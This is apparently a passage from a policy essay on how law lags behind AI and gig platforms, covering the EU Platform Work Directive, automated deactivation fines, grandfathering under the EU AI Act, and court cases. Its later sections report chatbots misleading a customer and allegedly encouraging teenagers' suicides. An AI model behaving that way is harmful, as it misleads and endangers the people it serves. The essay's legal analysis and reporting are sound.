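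The platforms' best argument is that gig work is flexible. A 2019 study of Uber drivers' hours by Keith Chen and colleagues, one of whom worked for Uber, estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from setting their own hours as they would have from less flexible arrangements. They gained because they could stop when something else mattered more. The study does not show that employment has to be inflexible, since British drivers still log in when they like.

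The conflict is over payment for waiting time. Suppose passengers request 150 trips an hour, each lasting 20 minutes, and the minimum wage is £12. If the company guarantees the wage only during trips, it pays £600 an hour however many drivers log in. If it must also pay for waiting, it pays £1,200 an hour for 100 drivers and £1,800 for 150, for the same trips. The company then has a reason to limit log-ins, and drivers lose some of their freedom to choose hours. If waiting is unpaid, drivers bear the cost when too many log in. Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich, economists at Berkeley, estimated before the vote that Proposition 22 would guarantee only $5.64 an hour after unpaid waiting and expenses.

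A company that loses a classification case still controls its pay algorithm. Researchers at Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers and reported in 2025 that average hourly pay, before costs and adjusted for inflation, had fallen from over £22 to just over £19 after Uber changed its pricing system in 2023. The drivers had been classified as "workers" for two years when the system changed, but that status guaranteed them only a minimum level of pay.

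### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive regulates both employment status and algorithms. The European Commission's December 2021 proposal presumed employment wherever a platform met two of five criteria, such as capping pay. Governments could not agree on the list, and on 11 March 2024, at the third attempt, they accepted a version without EU-wide criteria (Littler, *EU Platform Work Directive*). Parliament and Council adopted the directive in October 2024. Germany was the only government to abstain, according to *Zero for 27* (2026), a post on the personal blog Thoughts of European.

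The final directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show, under national law, that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform must then prove otherwise. For contracts that already exist on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date (Legal 500, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). It does not apply to tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a member state chooses to include them (Crowell & Moring, *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them*, 2025).

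The European Commission estimated that platforms wrongly treat about one in five of their workers in the EU as self-employed. The EU had an estimated total of just over 28 million platform workers in 2022. Arthur Cox's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) traces the figure of 43 million, which officials and campaigners often cite, to a forecast for 2025.

### Limits on what platforms may delegate

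The directive's main limits on algorithms protect genuinely self-employed people as well as employees, so a driver does not have to win a case about status to benefit from them. To begin with, platforms may not use automated systems to:

- process data about a person's emotional or psychological state;
- process private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives;
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work;
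- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union;
- infer sensitive traits such as ethnic origin, migration status, health, religion or sexual orientation;
- identify someone by comparing biometric data, such as a face scan, with a database of other people.

Under general data protection law, platforms can still check a driver's selfie against that driver's stored photograph. Consent does not make the other uses lawful, because a worker who needs the app can hardly refuse.

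For other uses, the platform must explain which automated systems it runs, what they monitor, and which factors matter most in their decisions. At least every two years it must evaluate how these decisions affect people, with workers' representatives taking part. The staff who oversee the systems must have the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline staff for doing so. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it. It must also consult representatives of its employed workers before introducing or substantially changing such a system.

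Under the strictest rule, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, end the contract, or do something equally harmful. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and must receive a reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two more weeks or, if it cannot, pay compensation.

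The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has restricted purely automated decisions with serious effects since 2018. It makes exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. The directive's rule on deactivation has no such exceptions.

Enforcement of the older rule has been slow. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority investigated how Uber deactivated accounts between 2018 and 2022. It concluded that Uber's systems had, without human involvement, suspended drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in a decision dated 17 August 2026. Uber has appealed, and it told Associated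 Press in *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026) that it had ended these policies years ago. It also denies ever automating permanent removals and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

A human decision can also be a formality. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber staff had done little more than a symbolic review before the company dismissed several drivers for alleged fraud, and it treated the dismissals as automated. The directive's requirements on reviewers' training and authority should make such reviews harder to defend, but inspectors will need to find out how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software.

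The directive lets software keep choosing who gets which job and at what price, subject to oversight and explanation. A courier who gets poorer offers every day may lose as much as one suspended for a week. Workers could argue that the poorer offers are equally harmful and need a human decision, but this is hard to prove with only the evidence on one person's phone. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of delegation, and fear the combined effect of many small steps more than any single one.

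### Which states met the date

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had fully written the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which draws on an EUobserver survey. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of it. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

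Germany had not published a draft law to implement the EU Platform Workers Directive. Its labour ministry told dpa-AFX, in *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (2026), that ministries were still coordinating. Poland's government promised a draft for late 2025, then for March 2026, and published it in August, a delay Interia criticises in *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary*. The draft received more than 700 comments. It is stricter than the directive requires and would let labour inspectors themselves reclassify workers, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026).

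Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) suggests that some governments may be waiting for the EU to weaken the gig-work directive, as it weakened its corporate sustainability rules earlier in 2026. Employers' groups have already asked for changes. Thoughts of a European calls such waiting a veto by delay, since a government can hold up a law it voted for by doing nothing. "Veto" is a little strong, because the Commission can take late states to the EU's Court of Justice, but that can take years. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million over a whistle-blower directive, more than three years after its deadline. Until a state writes the gig-work directive into national law, workers there generally cannot enforce it against a private company, so the company, or an AI agent working for it, faces a published rule that does not yet bind it.

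### California's law against firing by AI alone

California lawmakers considered algorithmic dismissal again in 2026, this time by ordinary employers. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to its notification requirements. On 30 September 2026 he signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

As National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* sets out, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result using the system's data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use the result if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system.

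If a warehouse's software flags a picker as too slow, the new law requires a supervisor to check the records, which might show that the scanner was broken for two days. But the statute does not define "primarily", so an employer may claim that the score was only one factor among several. The law partly addresses this by requiring the employer to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system. The fine is only $500 per violation, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office confirms in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that the law gives employees no right to sue under it.

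California's new law leaves out gig workers. The vetoed bill covered independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new bill still covered "deactivation" in April 2026, according to an analysis by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026), but ITPro reports that protections for gig workers were later removed. California thus protects employees from dismissal by software, but not the contractors whom Proposition 22 put outside employment law. The EU's directive covers platform workers of any status, but not workers in an ordinary warehouse or office. California's new law also leaves out automated hiring, which rejected applicants have challenged in court, whereas the directive's bans on data use apply from the start of a platform's recruitment.

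### The four dates

The lag starts when app-based driving reached each place.

| Stage | Britain | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Summer 2012: Uber opens in London | Summer 2012: Lyft lets ordinary car owners sell rides | December 2011: Uber opens in Paris |
| Recognition | 28 October 2016: tribunal rules for the drivers | June 2015: labour commissioner treats an Uber driver as an employee | 9 December 2021: Commission proposes the directive |
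| Enactment | 1996: Employment Rights Act | 18 September 2019: AB5 | October 2024: directive adopted |
| Application | 1996 | 1 January 2020 | 2 December 2026 |
| First enforcement | 17 March 2021: Uber starts paying after its final defeat | 10 August 2020: court order, which never took effect | None under the directive by early December 2026 |

The legal lag in Britain was about eight and a half years, even though the statute was older than the smartphone. Uber's appeals accounted for more than four of those years. In California, getting a court order took eight years, and Proposition 22 then removed the rule the court had enforced. The EU's lag has passed 15 years and is still growing. For automated deactivation alone, the Dutch fine would end the lag at 14 years and eight months, if the fine survives Uber's appeal.

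## Grandfathering and reliance: what a late law leaves in place

California's voters exempted the ride-hailing companies from labour law in a separate measure, but legislatures usually write exemptions for existing businesses into the new law itself. Lawyers call this grandfathering. The name comes from laws that several Southern American states passed from the 1890s, which imposed literacy tests on voters but excused men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote before 1867, when hardly any Black Americans could.

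Grandfathering is now common in ordinary regulation. Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, finds it in American rules on buildings, land use, professional licences, firearms, wills and immigration status. When a law exempts everyone already in the business, it ends the legal lag for newcomers but not for the firms whose conduct prompted it.

### Why lawmakers spare what already exists

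Fairness is the simplest reason for grandfathering. It seems harsh to make someone who lawfully built a house 30 feet from a road move it when the town later requires 50 feet. Moving the house would also cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the benefit would be mostly aesthetic. American towns are less lenient where safety is at stake and compliance is cheap. Courts have upheld orders requiring owners of existing septic tanks to connect to a new sewer and the operator of an existing sand pit to put up safety fences.

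Politics also favours existing businesses. Their owners know what a new rule will cost them and can organise against it, whereas firms that have yet to enter the market cannot. Shavell remarks that an exemption lets incumbents benefit without appearing to block reform, and suspects there may be too much grandfathering for this reason. Masur and Nash (2010) write in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* that affected businesses often ask for relief when the law changes. They add that scholars have mostly debated when relief is justified and largely ignored which institution should decide.

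Legal limits on retroactive rules are narrow. The American constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were lawful at the time. Courts also presume that Congress did not intend a civil statute to attach new legal consequences to past conduct, as the Supreme Court explained in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). But the Court added that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations. A statute that requires humans to make certain decisions from next year is therefore not retroactive, even if it makes last year's software purchase worthless. Legislatures can thus choose whether to exempt existing practice, except in the rare cases where a rule amounts to taking property.

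*Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) describes lawmakers' options for applying a new law, which range from compensating losses and exempting earlier investments, through applying the law later or only in part, to applying it immediately or even retroactively.

### The economics of legal transitions

Economists disagree about whether the law should provide any relief from such changes. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, treats a possible change in the law like any other business risk. A company that builds a coal plant accepts the risk that gas will become cheaper, and the government does not normally compensate it if that happens. If the company knows it will be exempt from future pollution limits, it has less reason to consider those limits when it chooses what to build. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, credits Kaplow with overturning the conventional wisdom and summarises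 his argument that relief weakens the incentive to anticipate desirable legal change and that, in a working market, people can insure against the risk instead.

Steven Shavell, also at Harvard, compares what a change would cost with what it would add. Suppose a factory installed a legally required smoke scrubber five years ago, and a better and cheaper one is now available. Society has already paid for the old scrubber, which still works, so replacing it brings only the additional reduction in pollution. In Shavell's notation, *x₁* is the amount already spent on precautions, *x\** the best amount to spend on a new precaution, *h* the harm if something goes wrong, and *p(x)* the probability of harm after spending *x*. The factory should keep the old scrubber if

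*p(x₁)h ≤ x\* + p(x\*)h*.

For instance, suppose the old scrubber leaves an expected harm of $300,000 over the remaining years. A new one would cost $250,000 and leave an expected harm of $100,000, a total of $350,000. The factory should keep the old one. A factory under construction should have to buy the new one, because without a scrubber it would cause far more harm. But if the old scrubber also comes to need $80,000 in maintenance as it ages, its total rises to $380,000 and the exemption should end.

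The argument applies only to precautions that last. Shavell would not exempt anyone from a new rule on how often to inspect a tank for leaks, because last year's inspections do not make this year's cheaper. But he counts staff training as lasting, such as teaching an airline's mechanics a procedure for overhauling an engine. He also limits the argument to rules that prescribe conduct. If the law instead makes a business pay for all the harm it causes, the business will do this calculation itself and needs no exemption.

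Shavell replies to Kaplow that an exemption cannot make anyone plan less carefully when the law has already prescribed what to do. The factory had to install the scrubber the regulator chose, and a good regulator would have allowed for later changes. This argument depends on an earlier rule, which is often missing during a legal lag. A company that replaces its case reviewers with AI before any rule exists chooses freely, and the prospect of an exemption can influence that choice.

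Both economists have a point in that situation, but at different times. Before the company dismisses its reviewers, the law should lead it to expect no exemption. After the reviewers have left, rehiring them may cost more than it is worth, and Shavell's calculation, which he extends to people who acted when no rule existed, may favour an exemption. Companies that foresee this have less reason to keep their reviewers. Economists call a no-exemption policy of this kind time-inconsistent, because it is the best policy to announce in advance but not the best one to carry out later.

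### The old power plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is the best-known American example of an exemption that lasted too long. The act required new power plants to meet strict federal limits but left older plants subject only to state limits, which were often looser. In 2007 many pre-1970 plants were still running, mostly on coal, and according to Shavell they produced most of the air pollution from American power plants.

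The exemption gave owners a reason to keep these plants open long after they would otherwise have closed them, because a replacement would have needed expensive pollution controls. Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz argued in a 2007 law review article that the rules had prolonged the lives of old plants. A 1993 study of electric utilities by Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found that stricter rules for new plants slowed the replacement of old ones. Howard Gruenspecht had described the same effect for cars in 1982. Strict emission standards raise the price of new cars, so some people keep their old, dirtier ones for longer. The exemption was not the only reason old power plants stayed open, since a plant is cheap to run once its construction costs have been paid off.

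Congress did provide for the exemption to end. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's rules, a plant could lose it after a major modification that significantly increased emissions, but not after routine maintenance. Owners and regulators spent years in court over the difference. In 2006 a court struck down a rule that would have distinguished the two by a spending threshold of 20 per cent of the cost of replacing the relevant equipment.

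Shavell criticises the agency's test because it overlooks modifications that leave emissions unchanged, even though a major renovation may be the cheapest time to install modern controls. He also shows that any spending threshold distorts behaviour by leading owners to bunch at or just below it. If a plant loses its exemption when it spends more than $20 million on a renovation, an owner whose best plan would cost $22 million may spend exactly $20 million, giving up a useful improvement to avoid paying for new controls.

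Shavell thinks the exemption should have had a time limit, or that owners should have had to justify keeping it. He also suggests taxing pollution, so that the owner of an old plant would have to weigh the damage. Congress had gone some way towards this in 1990, when it capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, including old ones, and let the owners trade permits. The cap began to apply in 1995, 25 years after the original Act. Even then, Congress gave out most of the permits for free, based largely on past fuel use.

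### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by risk. Its transitional rules for existing systems are in *Article 111*, which lawmakers amended in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That regulation also postponed the Act's main duties, the strictest of which apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring and AI safety components in medical devices.

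| System or model | Exempt if on the market or in use before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| AI that generates audio, images, video or text (duty to mark its output) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2030 |
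| AI in the EU's own large databases, such as those for borders and visas | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| All other high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | No date, unless the design changes significantly |

Most of these exemptions expire. The last one resembles the Clean Air Act's and covers private employers and banks, which make many of the decisions that affect people most. The postponement widened it by moving the cut-off for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, giving providers another 16 months, or two years for AI in regulated products, to bring exempt systems to market. No exemption protects a system that the Act bans, such as one made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

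The exemption covers a whole model, not just the copies already sold. The EU explains in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, that one unit lawfully on the market before the cut-off is enough. A company that sells a hiring tool to a single customer in November 2027 could therefore sell the same tool to a thousand more in 2029 without extra certification. According to the recital, the grace period is meant to give providers enough time and clarity. That reason fits a firm caught halfway through a sale better than one still signing up new customers two years later.

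The exemption also appears to cover businesses that use a system, because Article 111 refers to "operators", a term that includes them. If so, an employer that bought the tool in 2029 would not have to assign trained staff with authority to oversee it, as the Act otherwise requires. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply, including the GDPR's limits on purely automated decisions.

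A system loses its exemption if its design changes significantly. The EU stated in a recital to the original Act that "significant change" means much the same as "substantial modification", and included changes to a system's intended purpose. However, the Act defines a substantial modification partly as a change the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale. An exempt system may never have had this assessment. The law firm Cobalt's briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns that the regulation does not clarify which changes count, which leaves companies uncertain.

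The uncertainty matters because AI products change often. A provider might replace the language model inside its hiring tool every few months, and each replacement could count as a new design. If courts and regulators read the phrase broadly, most exemptions will end within a year or two. If they read it narrowly, a provider can modernise its product step by step and remain exempt. A broad reading may lead a provider to postpone an update that would reduce bias, because the update would bring all the Act's duties with it. Owners of old power plants faced the same choice, but competition may put more pressure on software firms to update, because customers will notice an outdated hiring tool sooner than they would an old boiler.

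### Reliance when an agency changes course

A legislature can generally change a law even if people have relied on it. American agencies have less freedom, because courts can set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning not properly reasoned. The Supreme Court has considered several times how far an agency must consider reliance interests.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, the Federal Communications Commission's decision to stop tolerating a single swear word on live television. It held that an agency must acknowledge a change of policy and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove that the new policy is better. The agency has to explain more if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. When the case returned in 2012, the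 Court set aside the findings against the broadcasters because they had not had fair notice of the new policy when they aired the programmes. The Court thus protected them for past broadcasts without guaranteeing that they could keep airing similar ones.

The longer a legal position lasts, the more people rely on it. Since the late 1970s the Labor Department had accepted that service advisers at car dealerships were not entitled to overtime pay, and dealers had built their pay schemes around this. The department reversed its position in 2011 with almost no explanation. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the new rule, pointing to the industry's decades of reliance on the old one. An agency that tolerates AI decisions for many years will similarly have to explain itself more fully when it stops, so a long legal lag makes the eventual rule harder to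 defend in court.

The clearest ruling on reliance is *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Under DACA, a programme created in 2012, about 700,000 people who had been brought to the United States as children could work and were protected from deportation. The government decided to end it in 2017. The Supreme Court set that decision aside by five votes to four, partly because the department had not considered how people had relied on the programme by enrolling in courses, starting businesses and buying homes. The department could have decided that other interests outweighed theirs, or that a longer winding-down period was enough. The memorandum that created DACA stated that it conferred no rights, and each grant lasted only two years. The Court accepted that these facts might weaken the reliance claims, but held that the department had to weigh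 them itself.

These cases protect people against thoughtless reversals but seldom prevent one that an agency has carefully justified. They can still delay a reversal, because an agency that loses has to start again. DACA, for example, outlasted the administration that tried to end it.

### A hypothetical office

A hypothetical example helps to separate the cost of complying with a late law from the pressure to avoid it. An insurance office decides 60,000 claims a year. Its 40 reviewers each cost €60,000 a year, or €2.4 million in total. The office spends €1.5 million on installation and severance pay to replace them with an AI system that costs €400,000 a year. This saves €2 million a year, so the office recovers the initial cost in nine months. Five years later, a new law requires a human to decide every claim.

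To comply, the office must find 40 reviewers, at a recruitment cost of €8,000 each, and pay them for nine months of training, which comes to €2.12 million in total. If the law applies at once, 45,000 claims will go undecided during the training. After the training, the office pays €2 million a year more than it paid for the software. Over ten years, leaving aside interest and the backlog, compliance costs about €22.1 million.

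The law stops an otherwise identical office that kept its reviewers from installing the AI system. The system would have cost €1.5 million up front and saved €20 million over ten years, so the law costs this office €18.5 million. Spread over 600,000 claims, that is about €31 a claim, compared with €37 for the office without reviewers.

By Shavell's test, an exemption makes sense only if a human decision is worth between €31 and €37 a claim to society. If it is worth less, the legislature should not have passed the law, and if it is worth more, the law should apply to both offices. The office that would be exempt will want the exemption over a much wider range of values, because it saves €22.1 million whether a human decision is worth €5 or €100 to a claimant.

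The claimants are unlikely to resist as hard. Even if a human decision is worth €50 to each of them, few people will campaign over €50. The backlog may turn some of them against the law, since a claimant would rather get a quick decision from software than wait nine months for one. Regulatory entrepreneurs could use those 45,000 people much as Uber used its passengers in New York.

### Phase-outs and cut-off dates

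A phase-out period lets an existing practice continue for a fixed time. American zoning law has used such periods to remove businesses from residential areas. They are meant to give owners time to recover their investment. Los Angeles gave many businesses five years under a 1946 ordinance, and a California court upheld this in 1954 against a plumbing supplier that had to move. But in 1991 Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that forcing out a lawful existing use in this way violated the state constitution. The township in that case had given an adult bookshop 90 days.

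Under the zoning theory, the insurance office would get only a short phase-out period. It recovered its investment long before the law passed, and it needs only nine months to train new reviewers. If the legislature gave it a year, the software could keep deciding claims in the meantime and there would be no backlog, though the office would still have to pay the €2.12 million. A phase-out therefore removes the strongest public argument for a permanent exemption, with little downside.

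Lawmakers can weaken a phase-out by postponing its dates. Regulators postponed the margin rules for swaps, and the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties before they applied. Each postponement gives firms reason to expect another and to put off preparing. A law can reduce this risk by setting intermediate duties, such as requiring people to decide a quarter of all claims after six months, so that a claims office has already hired staff by the time it asks for an extension.

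The cut-off date also affects whether firms rush to qualify for an exemption. The AI Act uses the date on which its duties start to apply, so providers have years to launch exempt products after the rules are known. An earlier date removes the incentive to rush. Under a Massachusetts statute that Shavell cites, the exemption from a new zoning rule covers only buildings and uses that existed, had lawfully begun, or had a permit before the first public notice of the hearing on the rule. A developer therefore gains nothing by hurrying to get a permit after reading the notice.

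A legislature regulating AI could set the cutoff for grandfathering at the date it publishes the bill. That protects firms that could not have known about the law and exposes those that were counting on an exemption. But bills often change or fail, and a company that must act on every published bill may hold back useful products because of rules that never take effect. An exemption for earlier practice can also be too broad, as it was when Congress shielded future swaps along with existing ones.

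### Notices that nobody may rely on the present law

Before it has a rule ready, a legislature or agency can warn people that it will not honour their reliance on the present law. In Britain, a Treasury minister, Dawn Primarolo, announced on 2 December 2004 that the government would close down schemes for avoiding tax on employees' pay, where necessary with effect from that day. In 2006 Parliament passed legislation on one kind of scheme, backdated to the day of her statement.

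A notice like this gives a firm a reason to anticipate change, which Kaplow thinks exemptions take away. With one, the insurance office would have known when it dismissed its reviewers that it might have to rehire them, and it might have kept some. Such a notice also weakens a later claim in court, although the DACA ruling shows that an American agency must still consider people's reliance on a policy even if it issued a disclaimer.

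Notices work less well against entrenchment, because a threat to ignore reliance is credible only if the legislature can later carry it out without harming the public. The British government could collect the tax because the money still existed and the people who owed it had used schemes that few voters would defend. If every insurer in a country has dismissed its reviewers, the legislature will face millions of people who need their claims decided, and the warning was addressed to the insurers rather than to them.

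### A duty to keep human capacity

Lawmakers could therefore require firms that delegate decisions to AI to remain able to make those decisions without it. EU financial law already has a similar rule for outsourcing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to have exit plans for technology services that support important functions, so that they can move those services to another provider or in-house. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration took a softer approach and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could erode their skills.

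Suppose the law had required the hypothetical office to keep eight of its 40 reviewers, who would go on deciding a fifth of the claims. Keeping them would have cost €480,000 a year, or €2.4 million over the five years before the new law. When the new law came, the office would have had to recruit and train 32 people instead of 40, saving only about €420,000. The requirement would not have been worthwhile on rebuilding costs alone.

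The result changes if every insurer has dismissed its reviewers. With no experienced people left to hire or teach recruits, training might take three years instead of nine months, and 40 new reviewers would cost the office about €7.5 million. If the office still had the eight original reviewers as teachers, it could train the other 32 in nine months for about €1.7 million. The duty would then cost €2.4 million and save €5.8 million. It would also let the office compare human and automated decisions on similar claims every year, which would give regulators the evidence they usually lack early on.

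An office has little reason to keep this capacity voluntarily, because it would pay for reviewers when its rivals don't, and it can expect to hire from other offices if the law changes. The duty would also need testing, because an insurer could keep eight people on the payroll who approve whatever the software recommends. Inspectors could switch the software off for a week and see whether the reviewers can still decide their assigned claims.

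## Lawsuits over AI harms while legislatures deliberate

A legislature can put off a bill on AI for years, but a judge has to decide a valid claim even if no statute mentions the technology. British judges decided Uber drivers' claims under a law from 1996. Since 2024, courts and tribunals in Canada and the United States have had to decide who is responsible when a chatbot misleads a customer, when software rejects a job applicant, or when a teenager dies after months of conversation with an AI. They have mostly relied on rules about negligence, defective products and discrimination that are decades older than the software.

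### How judges extend old duties

Much of this is common law, which judges develop from one case to the next. In 1910 a wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed, throwing him out of the car. He had bought the car from a dealer, and at the time injured people could usually sue only a seller they had a contract with. Courts made an exception for inherently dangerous things, such as mislabeled poison. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court extended the exception to any product that would endanger life if its maker was careless, provided the maker knew that people other than the buyer would use it. Buick was liable even though another company had made the wheel, because Buick could have found the defect by inspecting it.

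Cardozo kept the old principle and changed the list of things it covered. Congress did not pass a general car safety law until 1966, half a century later. But a New York ruling does not bind other states, and Massachusetts kept the old rule until 1946.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that were towing coal barges up the American east coast in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Their owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply receivers. A federal appeals court held the tugs partly responsible anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but that courts have the last word because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

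Congress had required radios on large passenger ships since 1910. Hand found that statute irrelevant because it required transmitters for calling for help, whereas the tugs had needed receivers for weather reports. The ruling departed less from existing practice than its principle suggests, because the trial judge had found that most coastal tugs already carried radios, often bought by their captains.

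The principle means that an AI company cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors test their products as little as it does. Following a voluntary industry code, a form of soft law, is not a conclusive defense either. Juries may be more forgiving than Hand. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes research finding that jurors give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. If no developer takes a certain precaution, a jury may conclude that it was not needed.

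### Air Canada and Workday

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But it also linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

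On 14 February 2024 the tribunal called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. It awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind any court, but it matters to delegation because a company that could disown its chatbot could avoid responsibility for a task by giving it to AI.

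In *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant supplies hiring software to other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screen applicants through Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in February 2023 under federal discrimination statutes, the oldest from the 1960s. These statutes apply to employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it was neither.

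On 12 July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed it a traditional part of hiring, rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Treating software differently from a human recruiter, she wrote, "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

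### Character.AI and OpenAI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk with AI characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies, alleging negligence and defective design. Her lawyers describe it as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

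Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect even if it was not careless, but it applies only to products, and courts have usually not treated ideas and words as products. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. At that stage she declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case.

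Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged him and was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, a standard test for whether a product is defective (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI denies this and attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*).

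Other families filed similar suits, and on 3 February 2026 a judge combined twelve cases into one proceeding and paused them all, as recorded in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Coordination spares several judges from deciding the same questions, but it made the Raines wait for people who had sued after them. In August 2026 the new judge was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

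### The social media verdicts

Lawsuits over social media and young people's mental health are several years ahead of the chatbot cases and show where those may lead. Families claim that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to make children use the apps compulsively. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court let negligence claims go ahead. Two years later she ruled that juries should hear them (Bloomberg Law, *Social media giants must stand trial*, 2025).

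The first plaintiff to reach a jury, known as K.G.M., was 20 at the trial and said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. A New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before in a case brought by the state, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Penalties in that case eventually came to $942 million.

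The trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta and YouTube both appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), so no appeals court has yet ruled on whether this use of negligence law is sound.

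### How long the rulings took

The table shows the time from the plaintiff's harm to the first ruling on whether the defendant could be legally responsible, and from the same harm to the date a statute on the same matter first took effect in any jurisdiction.

| Case | Harm | First ruling on responsibility | Statute on the same matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | November 2022 | February 2024: 1 year 3 months | Utah law barring companies from blaming their AI for misleading consumers, May 2024: 1 year 6 months |
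| Mobley | From 2017 | July 2024: about 7 years | New York City rule requiring bias audits of hiring software, enforced from July 2023: about 6 years |
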